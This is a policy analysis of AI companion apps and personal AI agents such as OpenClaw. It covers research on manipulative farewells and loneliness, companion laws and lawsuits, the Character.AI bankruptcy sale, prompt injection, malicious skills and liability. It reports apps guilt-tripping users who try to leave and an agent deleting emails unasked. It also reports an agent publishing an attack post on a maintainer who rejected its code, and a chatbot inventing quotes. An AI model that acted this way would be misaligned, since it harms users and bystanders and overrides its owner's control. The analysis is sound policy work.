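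The clearest attempts to prolong a conversation come when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, it said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers judged the app's reply manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the companion would suffer. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced none, so companies can avoid manipulative replies.

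The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the bot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the extra time, but enjoyment did not. Manipulative farewells also made some people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

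Manipulative farewells affect fewer conversations than the app figures suggest, because users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three other data sets. In another experiment, these farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app, which gives companies some reason to drop the tactic.

Character.AI's dispersed users write its personas, so they supply part of the product as well as consuming it. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), these personas include celebrities, children's cartoon characters and characters that present themselves as psychologists or doctors. They can also harm bystanders. Futurism reported that the platform had hosted imitations of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide. But every character runs on the company's servers, so the company can apply one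 filter to all of them.

### What the trials found about loneliness

The best evidence in favour of companions covers short periods. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further experiment, the benefit recurred over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit, and people underestimated how much the chatbot would help. These experiments are good evidence that companions can comfort people, but a week is too short to show how they affect someone's friendships.

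Longer trials have found much smaller effects. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between users of warm and cold models. Their estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an effect in either direction larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. But the trial compared two kinds of AI, so it can't show whether people would have been better off using neither.

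*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games without AI. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the claim that companions are inherently addictive.

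*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known trials, run by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

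This link is only a correlation, because participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could also explain the drop. The researchers did assign voice or text at random, and voice users were less lonely than text users once the analysis adjusted for time spent. But voice made people use the chatbot longer (about six minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with four with text), so adjusting for time undoes part of the randomisation.

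Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. Those who stayed heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for their wellbeing at the start. These links were small. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so the pattern could arise because Character.AI drew users away from friends or because users turned to it after losing friends.

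The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and others for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. That group also saw more people in person. The difference remained two weeks after the study among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Mood and general wellbeing did not change.

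The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than company. Some who lost access asked friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into ChatGPT. If ordinary use slightly reduces people's human contact, a law that covers only AI companions will not address that effect.

### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

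Trials of ordinary adults can easily miss rare and severe harm, and no ethical researcher would randomly assign suicidal teenagers to a flattering chatbot. Numbers from the companies are one of the few alternatives. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

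0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI gave the same 0.15% for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The 1.2 million is a rough count of the people who talk to ChatGPT while they may be in danger. It doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been suicidal without it. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. If the same ChatGPT users show these signs every week, they make up 0.15% of users over a year. If different people do each week, the yearly share could be as high as 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The survey's 1.4% falls between the two, so OpenAI's estimate can't show whether ChatGPT users plan suicide more often than other people.

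A small rate of detection errors also matters with this many users. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million.

The harm depends on how much the chatbot changes each person's risk of attempting suicide. If it raised that risk by one in a thousand, 1.2 million people would make 1,200 more attempts, or 1,200 fewer if it lowered the risk by the same amount. Families have blamed chatbots for deaths, while some student users of Replika have credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

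Still, the exposure figure is a good reason to regulate how chatbots respond in a crisis, because even a small improvement would reach a great many people. OpenAI estimated that a model update had already reduced undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%.

### Companion laws

California passed one of the first laws on AI companions, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's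 social needs, so it may also apply to general-purpose assistants.

Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington followed in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Most of the year's bills require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported in June that New York's legislature had unanimously passed a stricter bill that would bar companies from offering companions to anyone under 18 and fine them up to $25,000 per violation.

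Telling users that a companion is a chatbot probably won't do much by itself. The adults in the farewell experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, and 43% of those who kept writing still answered it politely. One who had tried to leave assured it, "You have been more than enough." Three-hour reminders would rarely have reached anyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Some Character.AI users talk for far longer, but a manipulative farewell can keep someone talking on the first evening.

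The federal GUARD Act would go further than most state laws. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Senator Hawley's office announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously on 30 April 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Duball reported that two House members introduced a matching bill the same day (*US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*).

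In late June the House overwhelmingly passed a children's online safety package, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted that differences with the Senate left the outcome unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators have called the House package "toothless".

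The wording of exemptions may matter more than the size of the fines. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted from state laws. Kirk and colleagues' survey suggests that a law exempting general-purpose assistants would leave out the products that most people use for companionship.

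Without a law specific to AI companions, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR in 2025 to fine Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and failing to check their ages. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that deal more directly with design. They would forbid providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would also have to send users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide.

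### The lawsuits

American states have also relied on older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, eight of them (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of advertising harmful products as safe. The states cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, or encouraged delusions. They also say that OpenAI used flattery and simulated emotion to make people dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

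A deception claim has an advantage over a companion law, because the state doesn't have to decide which chatbots count as companions. But it does have to prove that the company's public statements were misleading. A company could avoid such a claim by promising less, as it can with the privacy policies that the FTC enforces.

Private lawsuits seem to have changed Character.AI's product before most of the new statutes took effect. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of its characters. His family sued, and several states began investigating the company. Character.AI later restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, and early in 2026 it settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide.

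### 21 million accounts for sale

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court. They pointed to private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and warned that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors, since no law required those limits. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that characters had posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents.

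Forty attorneys general set nine conditions for any sale of the Character.AI app. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the company's 48-page draft contract. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, then offered $10 million for the app and its user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the deal needed a court order to transfer users' conversations without asking for their consent again.

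*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. That is about $1.50 per American account, though the price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The company denies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it is selling user data to a data buyer. Its reason is that the new owner will keep the service running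 and users will keep their chat histories. It also says that no under-18 accounts or data will transfer. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Leaving out minors' accounts is a meaningful concession, and pressure from the states probably helped win it. But it can protect only the minors the company has identified, and children have long known how to enter a false birth date. About 19 million other American accounts would pass to an owner their users did not choose, as happened with 23andMe customers' saliva samples. Users could delete their accounts, but those who have confided in a character for years would lose the character too.

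### Adult choice, free speech and age checks

Adults can reasonably object that their friendships, even with software, are none of the government's business. The trials offer little support for banning companions for adults, since the average effects are small and some people get comfort from them. Taking a companion away can also hurt users. De Freitas and colleagues note in their study of farewells that users reported reactions similar to grief when Replika removed erotic role-play.

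Respecting adults' choice to use AI companions doesn't require allowing every design feature. A user who says goodbye has chosen to leave, and a reply designed to keep her there is hard to defend as respect for her choice. A ban on such replies would let her keep using the companion and leave when she wants to.

Free speech is a harder objection to answer, because a companion's product is words. In May 2025 a federal judge in the Setzer case declined, at an early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review that decision. A month after the decision, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling concerned sexual material that states may already keep from minors, and most companion conversations don't contain such material. A rule that covers only the tactics a company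 uses when people try to log off would probably be easier to defend than one that bars teenagers from whole conversations.

EFF makes the strongest case against age checks. The revised GUARD Act accepts methods such as financial records or an age-verified app store account, all of which link to a person's real identity. Millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank. Parents couldn't decide for themselves to let an isolated teenager use a chatbot to practise talking to people. A small developer facing fines of up to $250,000 per violation may block all young users to be safe. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposes age verification and blanket bans, and favours parental controls and targeted safeguards.

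Supporters can reply that a ban for minors does little if anyone can claim to be 18. They can also point to checks that tell the company only that a user is an adult, not who the user is, and Duball describes the GUARD Act's requirement as privacy-preserving. Such checks would reduce the danger but not remove it, because somebody still has to see the evidence of age. Without them, a law against user harm would contribute to pooling. For example, Character.AI's buyer would have received intimate conversations linked to verified identities.

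Some protections don't require knowing a user's age. A company can direct all suicidal users to a crisis line, stop characters from claiming to be doctors, and let users leave when they say goodbye. Lawmakers could start with these protections and reserve age checks for sexual content, where the case for treating minors differently is strongest.

### A few suppliers, for now

Millions of people separately choose to use an AI companion, but most of the remedies discussed here apply to a few companies. In this respect, regulating companions resembles overseeing a single powerful actor. One update to ChatGPT can change how it answers more than a million people in crisis, which no law on users could do. But the companies differ from the federal agencies covered by the 1974 Privacy Act because their customers mostly want what they provide. A regulator can therefore expect users to object to its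 protections, and some will look for another provider.

AI companions may not need a company to provide them. Kirk and colleagues built their warm chatbot from Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the most advanced systems of the time, yet people still became attached to it. Compressed to half a byte for each of its 70 billion parameters, it takes up about 35 gigabytes, which an expensive home computer can hold.

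An AI companion that runs on its user's device need not send conversations to anyone. Conversations that stay there can't be sold in a company's bankruptcy or used for advertising, and police would have to search the device to read them. Google gave location records similar protection by moving them to people's phones. Developers of a free program also earn nothing from longer conversations, so they have less reason to make leaving difficult.

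Moving location records to users' phones addressed the problem of pooling them in one place, but much of the harm from AI companions is to the user. When a companion runs on the user's own device, no company can notice a suicidal conversation, check a teenager's age or correct a dangerous reply for everyone at once. The user can also remove any safeguards that came with the model. Laws could still regulate app stores and the sites that distribute models, but their operators see only the download, not the conversation.

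## Personal AI agents

A *personal agent* is an AI system that acts for one user through that user's accounts, files and devices. An AI companion mostly talks, but an agent can also send an email, delete a folder or book a flight. The best-known one, OpenClaw, is open-source software that anyone can download free and run on a home computer or a rented server. No company operates it for all its users, so nobody can correct every copy at once the way OpenAI can update ChatGPT.

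### From a message to an action

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the program in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It was a weekend project that let people control their computers by sending WhatsApp messages. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, explain how such agents work through the example of a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet:

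1. The *gateway* receives the message from a chat app and checks that the sender may give the agent orders.
2. The program gathers background from its *memory*, such as where the user lives, and adds a list of available tools.
3. A *language model* reads all this and chooses the next action. The user typically needs an access key from a company that sells the use of a model.
4. The program carries out the action with a *tool*, for example by looking up the forecast, and gives the model the result. The model then chooses another action, and so on until the spreadsheet is finished.
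5. The gateway sends the user a reply.

Users can also add *skills*, which are written instructions for new kinds of tasks, sometimes bundled with programs. Outsiders write many of them, and marketplaces offer more than a million.

An agent can't do much without access, so users give it their files, account passwords or keys, and often a browser that is already logged in. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, describe a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that make an agent dangerous: it can see private data, it reads material from outsiders, and it can send messages or act on other services. An agent that answers email meets all three. The model reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's email together, and it may mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar agents all mixed trusted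 and untrusted text in this way.

OpenClaw spread quickly despite these risks. Steinberger renamed the program twice in the last week of January 2026, after Anthropic raised a trademark concern. It gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, within four days of the second change. By 3 March it had 250,829, more than the popular web-programming library React had gained in ten years. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. But Li and colleagues credit OpenClaw with making agents accessible to people who can't program, because they could run it from a chat app they already had.

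In China the enthusiasm became known as the "lobster craze". Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised companies that built on OpenClaw, while the national authorities restricted state enterprises and agencies from installing it on office devices (CyberDesserts, 2026, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*). The restriction did not apply to ordinary users or private companies.

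### Half a million exposed agents, or 63,070

Two figures about OpenClaw often appear together, although they come from different companies that counted six weeks apart. The combined claim is that in March 2026, about 500,000 copies were reachable from the public internet and attackers could take over about 15,000 of them.

The smaller figure comes from a SecurityScorecard report that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 9 February. According to Heal Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, SecurityScorecard found exposed control panels at 42,900 internet addresses and judged 15,200 instances vulnerable to an outsider running commands on the machine. That is 35.4%, the share also given in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*.

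The larger figure comes from Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks. In an interview with VentureBeat on 24 March, he looked OpenClaw up on Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and read out "almost half a million", up from 230,000 the week before. The article doesn't give his search terms. A week later CyberDesserts also searched Censys, published its query, and found 63,070 live instances.

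Two earlier counts help put these in context, one from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and the other from Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Instances | How they were counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages titled with either of the program's earlier names |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Instances observed during the period |
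| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 42,900 | Internet addresses with an exposed control panel |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard, cited by CyberDesserts | 135,000 | Machines whose responses match the program's |
| 24 March | Maor, in VentureBeat | Almost 500,000 | A live Censys search, terms not given |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Live machines whose responses match the program's |

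Seven-eighths of exposed agents probably did not disappear in a week. Maor's search probably counted more loosely, perhaps including offline machines or several records for the same machine. The 63,070 figure is better documented and fits the other counts better. Quoting 15,200 beside 500,000 also suggests that only 3% of exposed agents were vulnerable, but the share in SecurityScorecard's scan was more than ten times as high.

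None of these figures count successful attacks. Censys found that most of the instances it saw required a secret token for access. The scans also miss agents that aren't exposed to the internet, though a malicious email or skill can still reach those.

CyberDesserts thinks the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 reflects real changes users made after weeks of public warnings. If so, publicity had a considerable effect on people no regulator was supervising. But the two counts come from different companies, and hiding an agent from the internet does not reduce what it can do.

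### Losses to the owner

On 22 February someone on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The main selling point was the executive's OpenClaw assistant. According to VentureBeat, the seller promised every conversation with the assistant, the company's production database, keys to a trading account, and personal details about family and finances. OpenClaw had stored everything in unencrypted files. When 23andMe went bankrupt, its customers' genetic data was sold. Data kept only on a user's own device can't be sold that way, but an agent can gather so much of it in one place that a single break-in exposes most of a person's life.

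Running an agent at home does not always keep its data there. VentureBeat reports that the security company Wiz found 1.5 million exposed access tokens at Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages to one another.

Personal AI agents can cause losses without an attacker. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) describe an owner who asks the agent to organise old emails. The agent decides that many have expired and deletes them without asking. A person tidying a mailbox by hand might make the same mistake with one message, but would probably notice it before repeating it a thousand times.

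*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, though the number partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. Most of the problems users discuss are fairly ordinary. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 521 weaknesses described in Reddit posts and GitHub issues. Poor control over who or what has access accounts for 35.3% of them, and injection of any kind for 16.7%. Software engineers have known for decades how to limit access, so many of these flaws should be fixable without a breakthrough in AI.

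### The Matplotlib volunteer

An agent can also harm people who have never installed one. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts, and he reviews changes that other people propose. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the proposal, which Willison (2026) describes as clearly AI-generated. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him as prejudiced.

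The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's post about this, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It was an OpenClaw instance on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. Security experts recommend these precautions, but they protected only the operator. The agent kept running for six days after publishing the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

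It is hard to know how much of this the agent did by itself, because an anonymous operator's account is difficult to check and a person could have told the agent to write the post. The damage to Shambaugh is the same either way, and it was fairly mild compared with a wrongful arrest. Rejected contributors could always write angry blog posts, but an agent can research and write one whenever anybody turns down its work, without a person having to spend an evening on it.

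A second AI system then made things worse when the news site Ars Technica covered the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had used a chatbot that couldn't open his blog and had made up plausible quotes instead.

### Many harmless agents and one queue

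Other harm comes simply from the number of agents in use. Suppose a clinic's booking website can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and 200 patients are waiting for a cancelled appointment. If each patient checks once a minute, the site receives 200 requests a minute. If each has an agent that checks every ten seconds, the site receives 1,200 and stops working for everybody, even though no agent has done anything unreasonable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each graze a few more animals ruin a shared pasture.

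Congestion doesn't fit neatly into any of the four routes to harm in section 1. It hurts both bystanders and the people whose agents cause it. It can also create pressure to join, because a patient without an agent has less chance of getting the cancelled appointment.

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, had a similar problem with people who used AI to write security reports. They used to pay anyone who found a security flaw, and AI made it easy to produce plausible reports. LWN describes how curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried to keep out the bad ones. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some people, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat. He ended the payments in January 2026.

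Stenberg blames people more than AI, and he doesn't consider AI reports worthless. He knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to a news story reproduced in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Ending the payments removed the reward for good reports too. The accounts of the case don't establish that autonomous agents sent the bad reports, which people hoping for a reward could produce with a chatbot.

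Governments have similar problems. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, examined services in 12 countries and found 84 surges in demand that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. In 87% of these surges, AI wrote legally sophisticated text, and in nearly all cases a person seems to have done the rest by hand. Some German social courts blame a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely on AI-generated claims, with some letters running to more than 4,000 pages.

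Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the 84 cases don't prove that AI caused the surges. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The effects so far have also been moderate, and many of the extra requests may come from people with valid claims who were previously put off by the paperwork. Charging fees reduces the number of requests partly by turning these people away again. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests to limit their number.

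Agents may crowd a service more than the same number of people would, because many of them use the same model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, groups of 50 agents running on a GPT model crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, apparently because each agent was trying to avoid the crowd. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, though less completely. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' travel time averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, because the people increasingly took the empty road.

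This was a game, and real navigation software knows where the traffic is, but the result still weakens the assumption that dispersed users act independently. Fifty people who separately choose the same model can make the same mistake, and the company that trains the model may be the only one able to correct it for all of them. A smarter model might not help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents that compete for a limited resource without knowing its capacity or how many others want it, and finds that greater intelligence can leave the group worse off.

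### Who answers for the agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and it breaks into an airline's booking system to get one. At least five parties contributed: the user, the people who wrote the agent, the company that supplied the model, the author of a travel skill, and the host of the server it ran on.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, would look first at whoever instructed the agent. At an event in September 2026, he described agents as tools and said that when a tool does what someone tells it to, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson was objecting to companies that describe agents as if they were people to avoid liability. A similar California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.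 They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

The tool comparison works well when the agent follows instructions, but less well in the airline example, where the user asked for a cheap flight and not for the agent to hack the airline. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing in the same week as Zweifel-Keegan's article. The main American hacking law covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without permission. The user didn't intend that, and an agent can't be prosecuted. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

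Weil's warning is most convincing about hacking law. A civil court could still find that the user was careless to give an agent so much power and leave it unsupervised. That would be reasonable for the operator who left an agent running for six days after it had attacked someone, but harsher on a beginner who followed the instructions and couldn't have predicted what the agent would do. Many individual users also couldn't pay for serious damage.

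OpenClaw's developers are an unpromising target for liability. The project had more than 1,800 contributors by late April 2026, according to Li and colleagues. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation was supposed to take over the project. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption is reasonable because few volunteers would publish code if a stranger's misuse of it could bankrupt them.

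A skill author who plants malicious code clearly has the intent that hacking law requires, so the difficulty is finding them. A model provider is much easier to find and can afford to pay damages. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Both proposals would give the airline someone to sue, but they would help Shambaugh less because writing a hostile blog post takes no hacking skill.

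The EU's AI Act divides duties among the companies that provide the model and the finished system, and the "deployer" that uses the system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents make it harder for each party to know what the others have done, which they call the "many hands" problem. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those intended for use in courts or in decisions about access to education. A general-purpose assistant might not count as high-risk, even if its owner gives it their bank password. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

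Two exemptions matter even more for OpenClaw. The Act does not treat someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. It also exempts most free and open-source systems that aren't high-risk, though certain bans and transparency duties still apply. A householder can break European data protection law with a security camera, as the Czech data protection office found František Ryneš had, but one whose agent misbehaves will usually have no duties under the AI Act. The company behind the model still has duties, and the voluntary code of practice for such companies includes extensive protection against misuse.

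### What still works on a machine the owner controls

OpenClaw is open source, so owners can remove any protection built into it. This drawback is limited because most owners are not trying to cause harm, and many will never change a setting.

Safe defaults are therefore still worth having. Censys says that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the owner's machine, and the project recommends a secure method for connecting from elsewhere. Tens of thousands of owners exposed it anyway, which suggests that the secure method was too much trouble. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's built-in defences succeeded only 17% of the time on average. Pirch and colleagues think that established methods from operating systems, such as having a separate part of the program control access to files, could prevent many of the problems, though some abilities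 would remain insecure by design.

New defaults also have to reach copies that people have already installed. Phone makers can send a fix to millions of devices, but in March VentureBeat found that OpenClaw had no central way to install one. Each owner had to update their own copy, and most had not.

Marketplaces are easier to supervise, because a skill passes through one site on its way to many users. An early audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, and investigators later raised the total to 1,184. ClawHub can remove the malicious skills it recognises, but scanners often disagree about which to flag. In a study of 67,453 submissions that Zheng and colleagues cite, three scanners agreed on only 0.69% of the skills that at least one of them had flagged. Some disagreement is natural, since one scanner looks for known malware and another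 for suspicious instructions. Rejecting every skill that any scanner flags would turn away many harmless ones, while waiting for all three to agree would let nearly everything through. Human reviewers could settle the doubtful cases, but checking a popular free marketplace by hand would be expensive, and owners could still install skills from elsewhere.

Activity logs would help a court decide what the user asked for and what the agent did on its own. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Businesses have reason to keep these logs because they may have to answer to the FTC. An owner running an agent at home controls the log and can delete it. The companies that supply models can keep records the owner can't alter, but the operator in the Matplotlib case switched between several companies' models, so no company had a full record of what the agent did. A complete log would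 also contain much of the same information that the thief offered to sell from the British executive's computer.

Companies that rent out servers may be the most overlooked intermediaries. Of the 63,070 exposed instances that CyberDesserts found, about 31,400, or half, were on the clouds of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. These companies could protect those machines without reading anyone's messages, by warning customers whose agents are open to the internet or by blocking outside connections until a customer asks for them. GitHub was in a similar position in the Matplotlib case. It hosted both the agent's account and its blog, and could have suspended either without knowing who the operator was.

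Compulsory insurance would compensate victims even when a user has no money. It works for cars partly because police can check a number plate against a register. There is no register of agents running on home computers, and insurers have little past data for setting prices. Insurance is more realistic for companies that sell or use agents, because their customers can demand proof of it.

An *agent identifier* would link an agent's requests to a responsible person, somewhat like a number plate. An owner could remove it from open-source software, but a website the owner doesn't control can refuse requests without one. Identifiers would also let a service limit requests per person. In the clinic example, a limit of two requests a minute for each patient would reduce the load from 1,200 to 400 requests a minute, however many agents each patient ran. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity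 for the most exposed government services for much the same reason, and more than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of it.

Identifiers burden people who have done nothing wrong. A freedom-of-information office that requires proof of identity will also learn who is asking about what, and some people won't ask. Banning a bad reporter from curl would be more effective if the reporter couldn't return under another name, but security researchers sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. A credential that confirms that a real person is within the limit without revealing who they are would avoid much of this, but people would have to trust its issuer not to keep a list.

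## AI assistants and wearable recorders as data collectors

Most people use an AI assistant that a company hosts, such as ChatGPT, and few run an AI agent on their own computer. The company can keep what users type and much of the data they connect. These records are often more revealing than a location history, and they describe many people who never used the assistant. So far, users have shared this information mainly to get help, but a newer worry is that they will have to share it to prove they can be trusted.

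### What people hand over

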